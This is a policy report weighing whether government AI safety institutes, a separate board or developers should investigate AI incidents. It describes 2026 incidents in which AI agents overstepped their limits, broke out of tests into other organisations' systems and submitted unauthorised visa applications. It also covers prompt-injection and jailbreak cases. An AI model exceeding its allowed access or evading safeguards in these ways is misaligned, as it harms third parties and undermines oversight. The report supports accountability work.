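# Should government AI safety institutes investigate AI incidents?

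## What the institutes do and what an incident investigation requires

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither has a published duty to find out what went wrong after an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Whether they should have that duty was a fairly abstract question until 2026, when AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves, using software tools) began getting out of test environments and into other people's computers. By the autumn, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents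 of their own, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. AISI also had an incident during its own testing. So far, the organisation running the agents has usually been the one to investigate.

### The two institutes

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had operated since April 2023. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) records that it became the AI Safety Institute that November, after the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, later renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute at the time, dates the change to 14 February 2025. The new name was meant to define the institute's remit. Kyle's statement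 in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) assigned it risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and left bias and freedom of speech to others.

Andy Burnham's government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2026, and a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. AISI's work continued. DSIT (2026) reported in its last annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, had access agreements with the major developers and employed over 100 technical staff. AISI puts its funding at £66m a year. Its staff also research how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how people can keep control of systems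 that don't, which is close to the subject matter of an incident investigation.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced its conversion into a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre, a phrase from the full title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. Its official name is now the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI remains the more familiar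 abbreviation and is used here for every period.

NIST has tasked CAISI with making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, assessing foreign systems, and helping to write guidelines and voluntary standards. CAISI also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its listed tasks do not include investigating incidents. CAISI is also small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, says AISI has more than three times as many staff, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen people.

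Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree, but probably only about what to count. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10m a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer made AISI's funding "almost six times" CAISI's. AISI's £66m comes to roughly $88m at the exchange rate in a New York Times report from May, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Divide that by the $10m that Congress appropriates and the ratio is 8.8, near enough to the Associated Press figure. Transformer also counts half of a $10m federal loan that CAISI has over two years, which makes $15m and a ratio of 5.9. (The same New York Times report sets £360m of British money beside CAISI's $10m. At £66m a year, the £360m has to be a sum for several years, so that comparison flatters AISI.)

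The gap has probably widened since. The UK government announced another £120m for AISI in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which didn't specify the period the money covers. In the US, one House bill would have raised CAISI's funding to $20m and a broader draft would have authorised $100m, but Congress had passed neither as of July, when Transformer described them.

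### What a testing agreement gives

Both institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary testing agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all had one with CAISI by June 2026, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. AISI's red team, which attacks a model's safeguards as a hostile user would, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, The Indian Express reported. The team passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults and report back.

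The weakness of voluntary testing is that either side can stop. In September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with UK testers until American labs had done their own tests. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a Financial Times report, raised in Parliament, that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from AISI. By 12 October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. An evaluation can tolerate a few weeks' delay, but an investigator who relied on the same goodwill would need it when the developer had most reason to refuse. Permission to test a model also does not imply permission to read the records of what it did during an incident.

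### Five jobs that people run together

Much of the argument about "investigating" AI incidents mixes up activities that need different skills and different powers:

- Evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release.
- Incident reporting gets news of an event from the organisation that had it to somebody who can act on it.
- Emergency response stops the harm, by halting agents, closing accounts, patching holes and warning victims.
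- A safety investigation works out why the event happened, in order to prevent a repeat. It doesn't assign blame or penalties.
- Enforcement decides whether somebody broke a rule and what the penalty should be.

The British response to a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026 separated several of these tasks. Burnham thought AI tools had probably enabled the attack. He ordered an urgent investigation into its cause and a separate expert-led review to draw lessons for the rest of government. Tougher fines and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. All of this is in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

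Other plans separate these roles less clearly. The October Budget put £40m into a National Agentic Security Unit to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", as quoted in Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Those two tasks conflict. A responder wants to shut off the agent and repair the damage at once. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. An investigator wants everything left as it is until someone has copied the evidence. There is a similar tension between reporting and enforcement, since a company that expects a fine for what it reports has a reason to report less, or to let its lawyers write the report.

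### The steps of an investigation

First, someone has to find out that an incident has happened. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked how AISI receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, cited the institute's collaboration with developers and mentioned no duty to report (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers may not know about an incident until they look for it. Anthropic identified its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, The Indian Express reported in August. Finding out about incidents therefore requires a definition of what counts as one, a reporting deadline, and an obligation on someone to look for them. The British government said in October that it would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting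 of serious incidents and near misses, and to ensure "serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed", in Narayan's words, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine.

The evidence also has to be preserved. Companies delete logs on a schedule, replace models with newer versions and rent machines that disappear when a job ends. OpenAI took one of the models in its July incident offline, a sensible precaution that doesn't harm an investigation as long as someone keeps a copy. In several of the 2026 cases an outside firm, Irregular, was running the tests, so the developer, the testing firm and the victim could each hold part of the record. An investigator needs a way to make all of them preserve their evidence within hours, through either a prior commitment or a legal order.

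To reconstruct the incident, investigators turn those records into a timeline of what instructions the agent had, what it did, how other systems responded, and what the staff saw and when. The outcome alone is a poor guide to what happened. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking can look correct even though the agent made a serious mistake on the way, and only the full set of steps will reveal it. Investigators also need to interview staff, because logs don't record why an engineer left a network connection open.

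A timeline gives the order of events. To find their causes, the investigator also has to change one condition at a time and check whether the event still happens. For example, the investigator might test whether the agent would have done the same with a clearer instruction, with its safeguards on, or with no internet connection. These tests require technical staff, computing power and a good deal of access.

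To publish its findings, an investigator must be able to decide what to release. Some redaction is unavoidable because developers have trade secrets and governments have classified material. A useful report on a break-in also describes the weakness that the agent exploited, which the victim may not have repaired yet. Who decides what to redact is a current issue in the United States, where the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer.

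The last step is follow-up, since a recommendation does little unless someone checks six months later whether the developer acted on it. The least demanding arrangement would require the developer to reply publicly and explain any recommendation it rejects. Today no frontier developer is legally required to answer or follow CAISI's recommendations.

### Why the exact model and its surroundings matter

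Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI incident, unlike an aircraft crash, because a model is a file, and anyone who has the file and the environment it ran in can run the episode again. How much this helps depends on how closely the rerun matches the original.

An incident investigator first has to identify which version of the model was involved. Developers keep several versions of a model in use at once, and further training or new safety settings can change how a model behaves under the same product name. After AISI's agents misbehaved in July, Narayan told The Indian Express that the versions involved weren't available to the public. An outsider who bought ordinary access and tried to reproduce the behaviour would have been testing a different version.

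The logs have to cover the agent's whole run: the instructions, any reasoning the model wrote out before acting, every command it gave to a tool and every result. Even complete logs may leave some questions unanswered. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that AISI could not yet establish when the agent in its own incident understood that it was acting in the real world.

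The same article gives the best argument for investigating more than the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed their incidents within about two weeks of one another. All three involved agents overstepping their limits during cybersecurity tests, but the set-ups had little in common. OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in their test environment. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the agents' full capabilities. An investigator who examined only the three models would miss most of this, and might recommend retraining a model when the remedy was to close a network.

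Reruns also have to be numerous, since a model can act differently each time. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in any one run, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Treat Anthropic's three incidents as three runs out of 141,000, and *p* is about 1 in 47,000; an investigator would then need about 141,000 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. That is far too gloomy as an estimate for any single incident, because it averages over all the tests in which nothing was amiss. In the precise configuration that failed, *p* might be one in ten, and 29 runs would do. Hence the value of having the configuration. (It won't make the rerun perfect. The investigator needs a replica of the victim's systems, and a model may behave differently if it picks up signs that the replica is a test.)

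How much access to the model an investigator needs depends on the question. Black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, is enough to measure how often a behaviour occurs and which conditions change the rate, provided that the developer supplies the right version. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its internal activity as it runs. An investigator can then confirm which version is being tested and look for internal signs that, say, the model was treating a real website as part of an exercise, although the methods for reading such signs are still immature. Grey-box access is in between. For instance, a developer might share a model's hidden reasoning or remove its safeguards but keep the weights to itself. Black-box access and the network records would probably be enough to show that an open network connection caused an incident, but outputs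 alone may not explain why an agent tried to deceive a stranger.

There are three main positions on who should investigate AI incidents. The first is that the institutes should do it. The second is that a new, separate board should do it, with advice from the institutes. The third is that investigation should be left to developers and to private reviewers, such as the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who examine an incident with the developer's consent. Supporters of the three positions disagree about whether the institutes have the technical ability to investigate, whether they are independent enough, and what legal powers the work requires.

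## The case for giving the institutes the job

AISI and CAISI already employ some of the few people outside the developers who have reconstructed what an AI agent did and tested why it did it. Their staff know the models and the engineers who built them, and could use what they learned from an investigation in the next round of tests. A government that set up a separate investigator would need people with the same skills, and would probably hire them away from its own institute.

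The argument is good, and much stronger in Britain than in the United States. But parts of it show only that the institutes should help with investigations, not that they should run them.

### Scarce expertise

CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger "CAISI+" with special hiring powers and better pay to attract 80 to 150 technical staff.

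There is also no large private workforce ready to do this work. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation. The plan starts from the view that no healthy market in independent verification exists yet, so government would have to examine developers itself.

The best objection is that analysing a model is only part of an investigation. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incident management with more than 400 participants, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists the problems they raised. Ordinary security monitoring can miss prompt injection, hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. An agent can reach several connected services, so isolating one machine may not contain it. Participants also wanted better ways to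 preserve evidence and to control the accounts and passwords that agents use. They said incidents are difficult to reproduce when a model's output varies, which is a problem for model evaluators. Most of the other problems belong to digital forensics, which cybersecurity agencies and private firms have practised for decades.

So a team needs both skills. Model analysis is probably the rarer one, so it is hard to imagine a competent investigation without people like those at the institutes, though that doesn't mean they should be in charge.

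ARI raises a different worry. It thinks government can keep deep expertise but probably can't supply enough of it to examine every developer continuously. This is less of a problem for an incident investigator, which can choose its cases, though it would have to be quite selective given the number of incidents in 2026.

Whether the institutes already have the people depends on which institute is meant. AISI is much the larger and has already had to examine an incident of its own. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and credit CAISI with none, Transformer found. (Developers choose what to print in those documents, so the count is a poor measure of skill. It does suggest which institute they were hearing from.)

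CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). An investigation can take longer than either director's tenure, and someone has to be there at the end to defend its findings to a developer that objects to them.

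### Access and working relations

An institute that has a testing agreement with a developer has a head start in investigating an incident there, because its staff know whom to call and have handled confidential models before. That could matter a lot in the first days, while evidence is disappearing.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument for having NIST, CAISI's parent agency, receive reports of AI incidents. NIST has no enforcement role and has good relations with industry. The paper compares it to NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for aviation as a neutral party, so that pilots don't have to confide in their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Reporting to the proposed hub would be voluntary, its staff could follow up credible reports, and it would cost an estimated $10m to $25m a year. The hub would have far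 less power than an investigator, but the same reasoning applies to both, because people talk more freely to an organisation that can't punish them.

However, the institutes' agreements cover testing, not the records of a break-in. An institute might also be reviewing its own work if it tested the model before release and missed the fault.

Some tests require the deepest kind of access, to the model's weights. The institute would have to host the model itself, in a secure facility that CAISI doesn't have. FAS concludes that without a secure cluster, CAISI+ couldn't host model internals at an acceptable risk of theft. It therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist attacks by other countries. The facility could be modest in size. FAS cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B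 model. Setting up CAISI+ as a whole would still cost $155m to $275m, at least fifteen times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

Any other government investigator that wanted to hold the weights would face the same security problem. Building two secure facilities would waste money, but two organisations could share one, or an investigator could work on the developer's premises.

An investigator also needs good working relations with other agencies, and CAISI's seem weaker than its job description suggests. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Anyone investigating an AI agent that exploited an unknown software flaw would want to be part of that initiative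 from the start.

### Competition for staff, and what the next tests would gain

A new investigation board would compete with the existing institute for specialists, which could leave a country with two weak organisations instead of one adequate one. A board that wanted twenty specialists in advanced models would need the equivalent of a fifth of AISI's technical staff, if that staff numbered exactly 100, or perhaps half of everyone at CAISI.

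But an institute faces the same shortage of specialists. Somebody who spends six months reconstructing a break-in isn't testing the next model. Incidents come in clusters, as they did in the summer of 2026, and ministers who have just read about three break-ins will also want new models tested quickly. A single employer has the advantage of being able to move people between the two jobs as needs change, but it can also move them off an awkward investigation because a product launch is due. A board that borrowed specialists for each case would avoid some of the duplication, provided that the institute had to lend them.

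The remaining argument is that investigating incidents would help the institutes design better tests. If an investigator found, for example, that an agent ignores its limits once a task has run for ten hours, evaluators who had only tried two-hour tasks would need to know. Evaluators at the same institute would hear about it long before publication. They would also hear about the failed reruns and odd settings that never get into a final report but are often needed to build a good test.

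But other developers and private reviewers need the lessons of an incident as much as the institute does, and a published report reaches all of them. In-house learning is most useful when publication is slow or forbidden. CAISI is in that position now, but that is not a good reason to prefer it as the investigator. Evaluators might also treat every incident as a gap in testing, and respond to a misconfigured network with a new evaluation.

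### What the proposals would have the institutes do

No published plan makes the full case for giving the institutes this job. FAS comes closest to naming an institute, since its proposed CAISI+ would grow directly out of CAISI. CAISI+ would have three functions: evaluating models, researching reliability and security, and "Emergency Assessment & Response". For the third, FAS would make the director the principal adviser on AI risks, by law, to the president and the National Security Council. The director could contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees and issue threat warnings. Within six months, CAISI would also build on its voluntary agreements to draw up protocols for emergency access to models.

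The president uses an emergency assessment to judge how dangerous an event is and decide on an immediate response. A safety investigation would draw on some of the same staff and evidence but might take a year, and FAS doesn't list it among the core functions.

FAS thinks existing legal authorities may be enough for the core work of CAISI+. Its memo recommends that the White House look for gaps in federal powers, including a possible need for incident reporting and for subpoenas like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The executive branch would then report to Congress on any new laws required, but FAS doesn't ask Congress to give CAISI+ incident-reporting or subpoena powers.

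In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, asked the government to build a capacity to investigate incidents, but outside AISI. Its paper *AI incident reporting*, which Shaffer Shane wrote before AISI changed its name, recommended that DSIT build the capacity to "monitor, investigate and respond to incidents", possibly with a pilot database. The team could sit in the department's central function for AI regulation. AISI, then part of the same department, would receive early warnings for its risk assessments.

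The range of incidents Shaffer Shane had in mind helps explain the choice. His list includes wrongful benefit decisions, discrimination, AI companions that manipulate their users, and the misuse of AI for biological weapons. AISI's narrower remit would now be a poor fit for the whole list, and DSIT no longer exists. Anyone reviving the proposal would have to decide whether the investigators should follow AISI into the centre of government, next to the prime minister, or go to a body that deals with a wider set of harms.

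The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) advises organisations that use AI in their own operations. It focuses on observability, meaning how well an organisation can see what its system is doing and why, and controllability, meaning whether it can stop or isolate the part that has gone wrong. For instance, a company that can switch off an agent but has no record of its reasoning may have to shut down far more than necessary.

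In one of its invented cases, an AI agent in a warehouse reads an outside report that contains hidden instructions. Overnight, the agent ships goods that nobody ordered. One supplier blames unexpected commands, another reports that its system worked normally, and the cause remains unknown. The proposed remedy includes live inspection of messages between components and a way to block abnormal commands.

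The framework covers detection, analysis, containment and recovery. It leaves out the stage after an incident, when most of an investigation would take place, and gives the Japanese institute no power to investigate. The framework is still useful, because an investigator who arrives a week later can only read the records that somebody kept. NIST is doing similar work in the United States, writing voluntary incident-response guidance with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to ExecutiveGov. An institute can do this work well regardless of who investigates.

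### The Apollo incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a government investigator might work. Ortega wrote it at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. The proposed regime would be compulsory for developers of the most advanced models, would deal only with threats to national security, and would have three phases.

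In the Preparatory Phase, before releasing a model to the public, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk in areas such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose the developer has claimed that its model can't help a technically skilled amateur to attack critical infrastructure, and then finds the model coaching one through an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is now false, so the developer must report the event, even if the attack doesn't cut off any power.

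Staff can check an event against a text they already have, which is easier than judging whether it "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, the test in the OECD definition that Ortega criticises. The obvious weakness, which Ortega acknowledges, is that a developer that claims less has less to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on a few broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

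The restriction to publicly released models is a bigger problem than it would have seemed in early 2025. The regime as drafted would not have covered AISI's own incident of July 2026, which involved unreleased versions. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write national security cases for internal use, an extension that looks essential after 2026.

The Rapid Response Phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer must notify the agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, and briefly describe what happened, what effects it had and what has been done so far. If necessary, the agency coordinates containment with other parts of government and with companies. For an attack on the power grid, that could mean warning the operator and giving the attacker's details to the police.

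Investigation comes in the third phase, Hardening Defenses, once the immediate danger has passed. The agency may analyze the root cause and obtain whatever it needs from the developer. In Ortega's paper, this means documents, test results, "extensive black-box access" and some white-box access. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the same plan, describes the access as grey-box and some white-box.

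Ortega imagines a case in which an attacker uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer reports it after six hours. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins its analysis and gets the complete log of the attacker's exchanges with the model, including the developer's instructions to the model and the model's written reasoning. In the log, the agency finds a new jailbreak, which is wording that gets past a model's safeguards. Here it gets past Llama Guard, a small model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs.

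The investigators then vary the attacker's input piece by piece to see which parts made the jailbreak work. They can do this faster if they have the logits, the scores a model gives each possible next fragment of text, as well as its final answers. Ortega wants white-box access mainly to speed up this black-box work, and says current methods can't reliably explain a model's output from its internals.

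The agency then goes beyond investigation. It orders the developer to add fraudulent emails to its national security case, and gives the same order to every other developer that had overlooked the risk. It also turns the jailbreak into new test questions that developers must run before release, so the incident leads directly to the next evaluation.

Ortega refers only to "a government agency", without naming one, and a footnote leaves its technical capacity outside the paper's scope. An institute could fill the role, and the scarcity of expertise is a reason to think it would at least have to help. The paper is evidence for the functions an investigator might need, but it doesn't argue that AISI or CAISI should be the investigator.

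### The price of being able to give orders

Under this regime the agency would be both a safety investigator and a regulator. Ortega draws precedents from aviation and nuclear power, which differ on whether one agency does both jobs. In American aviation, the NTSB finds the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them compulsory. After the crash of Colgan flight 3407, for example, the FAA raised the minimum experience for co-pilots to 1,500 hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigates serious incidents at power stations and changes the rules.

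A drawback of separating the investigator from the regulator is that the investigator can only recommend safeguards. The NTSB has repeatedly urged that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast, including after a mid-air collision in Alaska in 2019. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the FAA had still not acted on the recommendation when a bill in Congress proposed to compel action. An AI investigator with the same limit could also spend years recommending the same safeguard.

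Witnesses will be less candid if the investigator can also order companies to make changes. An engineer who left a network connection open may find it embarrassing to tell the truth to an investigator who can only publish a recommendation. But if the investigator can order his employer and all its competitors to rebuild their test environments, the employer has a large financial interest in what he says. Lawyers will sit in on the interview. He'll probably answer only the questions put to him, and the doubts he had the week before may never come up.

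Compulsory powers (legal powers to require records, testimony or access) can recover some of this. A subpoena will produce an email if the investigator knows to ask for it, but it is much less useful for uncovering near misses that only the people in the room noticed. Aviation deals with those through confidential reporting, and pilots and others who promptly report a near miss almost always qualify for immunity from discipline, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute.

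The nuclear example suggests that an agency can tolerate the loss of candour if it can observe operators directly. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the commission has kept at least two of its own staff at every plant, so it relies less on what the operator chooses to mention. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable presence inside developers. They depend on voluntary access, which they could lose if they had the power to order changes. Croxton and colleagues recommended NIST because it enforces nothing, whereas Ortega's agency could compel the whole industry. A government can't give an institute that power and still count on the goodwill it had when it enforced nothing.

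The sensible version of this position would therefore let the institute investigate and recommend, and leave orders to another body. The two would still have to be truly separate. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that the Canary commentary discusses, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, and developers would notice that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

### Who would investigate under the 2026 proposals

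Several American proposals from 2026 mention CAISI or incident investigation, but none of them would have CAISI investigate incidents. A draft federal framework in June would have written CAISI into law and assigned it work on standards, voluntary guidance and national security risks, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would send incident reports to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department who, on the Canary commentary's reading, would have no power to investigate them.

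ARI's August plan comes closer to giving the institutes the job. Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly, and a report could trigger a "for-cause examination", an inspection prompted by a particular concern. A federal regulator, which ARI does not name, would conduct the examination, and accredited private verifiers could do some of the work. CAISI would supply technical analysis for the safety standards.

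Other plans put the work outside CAISI. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's proposal for the Defense Department to track, analyse and remedy incidents in its own use of AI. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes an Aspen Institute framework under which individual states would investigate AI incidents much as the federal government investigates air accidents.

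The White House has concentrated on getting companies to disclose. In October its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force Trump had just set up, declared that developers must report and remedy security incidents. It named no penalty for those that don't, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The incident that prompted the declaration would have been a good case for an investigator. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. Anthropic reported this, told the task force that the activity had stopped, and published its own account.

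## The case for a separate board advised by the institutes

An institute that tests models can contribute to an incident. Suppose its red team finds a weakness in a model's safeguards, the developer repairs it, and the institute tests the repair and is satisfied. Two months later, an attacker gets past the same safeguards with a slightly different method. An investigator would have to ask whether the developer repaired too little, whether the institute tested the repair too narrowly, and whether the developer released the model because the institute seemed satisfied. If the institute led the inquiry, its staff would have to judge their own colleagues.

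This is self-review, in which an investigator examines events that its own earlier work may have contributed to. It can go wrong even when everyone is honest. The people who designed a test left things out for reasons that seemed good to them, and those reasons will probably seem good to them again. Even if they review their work fairly and find no fault, the developer and the victim can't tell whether the review was fair. So a separate investigator also protects an institute that did nothing wrong.

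Government advice and standards raise the same problem, because a developer might have an incident as a result of following an official guideline exactly. AISI was itself running the agents in its July 2026 incident, so if it had been Britain's official investigator of AI incidents, it would have had to investigate itself.

An institute that led inquiries would often have to step aside because its own work was in question. CAISI has testing agreements with the leading American developers, so a serious incident at one of them would quite possibly involve a model it has tested, though several of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased versions, which an institute may never have seen. An investigator that steps aside in many of its biggest cases isn't much use, so the proposal is for a separate board to lead, with the institute as its technical adviser.

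### Why Congress moved the transport board

The usual model is the NTSB. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. The FAA writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control, so the board had to investigate crashes in which the FAA's rules, inspectors or controllers might have been at fault, while relying on the FAA's parent department for administrative support. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the board fully independent in 1975.

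*Fly By*, Featherston and Sterman's investigation of how the NTSB works, quotes the Act's reasoning for the change. Under that reasoning, the board may have to reach critical conclusions about the department, and no agency can do that properly unless it is "totally separate and independent from any other". The argument is about structure, so it applies whether or not anyone at the department ever pressured an investigator.

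The comparison with AI is good but not exact. The FAA makes binding rules and decides which aircraft may fly, so its mistakes can contribute directly to a crash. CAISI makes no binding rules and can't stop a release, so its share of the blame for an AI incident would usually be smaller and its conflict of interest weaker. That would change if Congress made CAISI's tests a condition of release.

Moving the board out of the department was only part of what made it independent. The U.S. Code's *National Transportation Safety Board* chapter currently gives the board five members, at most three of them from one political party and at least three with technical or professional qualifications. They serve five-year terms, and the president may remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On paper, this gives them much more job security than Collin Burns had at CAISI, where he spent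 four days.

The board also sends its budget requests and testimony directly to Congress, and no other agency may require approval first. It can order a government department to answer written questions, and the public can read the answers. An AI board would need a similar power, since the institute's test results and its emails with the developer could matter as much as the developer's logs.

### The ROOT CAUSE Act

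On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The bill would put the board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure.

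According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would identify the root causes of significant cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. It would have no power to regulate or enforce, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, so they would be safety investigations. The bill also provides for regular oversight by Congress and for rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material.

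The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and would need a majority vote to open one. The NTSB has much less choice in aviation, where the law requires it to investigate every civil accident. Some selection is sensible for AI, given how many organisations OpenAI alone had to notify in 2026. But a majority could also vote not to open a case that would embarrass the government. Published criteria are a partial safeguard, because outsiders could see if the board ignored them.

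AI incidents would be only part of the board's work. ExecutiveGov says the board would review major cyber incidents, including those that involve cyber terrorism or AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, gives a series of technology outages as background to the bill, some of which may have had nothing to do with AI. Conversely, a chatbot that helped somebody make a biological weapon would seem to fall outside the board's remit, unless a cyber incident was also involved.

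Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor ExecutiveGov mentions a subpoena power or any role for CAISI. The rules on access to information could create compulsory powers or merely set a procedure for requests. A companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would have CISA recruit AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and private companies. Under the package, CISA would apparently build its own technical staff instead of borrowing CAISI's.

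CISA would be in a weak position to support a new investigative body. Democratic lawmakers say that nearly 1,000 of its employees, about a third of the workforce, have been "fired, sidelined, or pushed out" since January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. The lawmakers are critics of the cuts, but the problem would remain even if the losses were somewhat smaller.

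### A board inside CISA

Putting the board in CISA would separate it from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The board could then say that CAISI had tested a model badly without criticising its own agency. In that respect, the bill addresses the conflict described at the start of this section.

But CISA does a lot of government cyber work itself, and the board might have to criticize that work. ExecutiveGov reports that in June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to prioritize software flaws for repair according to risk. If an AI agent broke into a federal system through a flaw whose repair an agency had delayed under this order, the order would be among the causes. Two other bills in the November package would add to the problem. One would have CISA advise agencies on securing their own AI agents. The other would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's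 role as the lead agency for the information technology sector, which the department would carry out through CISA.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July, would go further. It would require developers to report certain incidents to the department within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress passed both this bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act, the investigator and the regulator would share a department, as the NTSB and the FAA did in 1967. The board might then have to decide whether its own department had ordered a shutdown too late.

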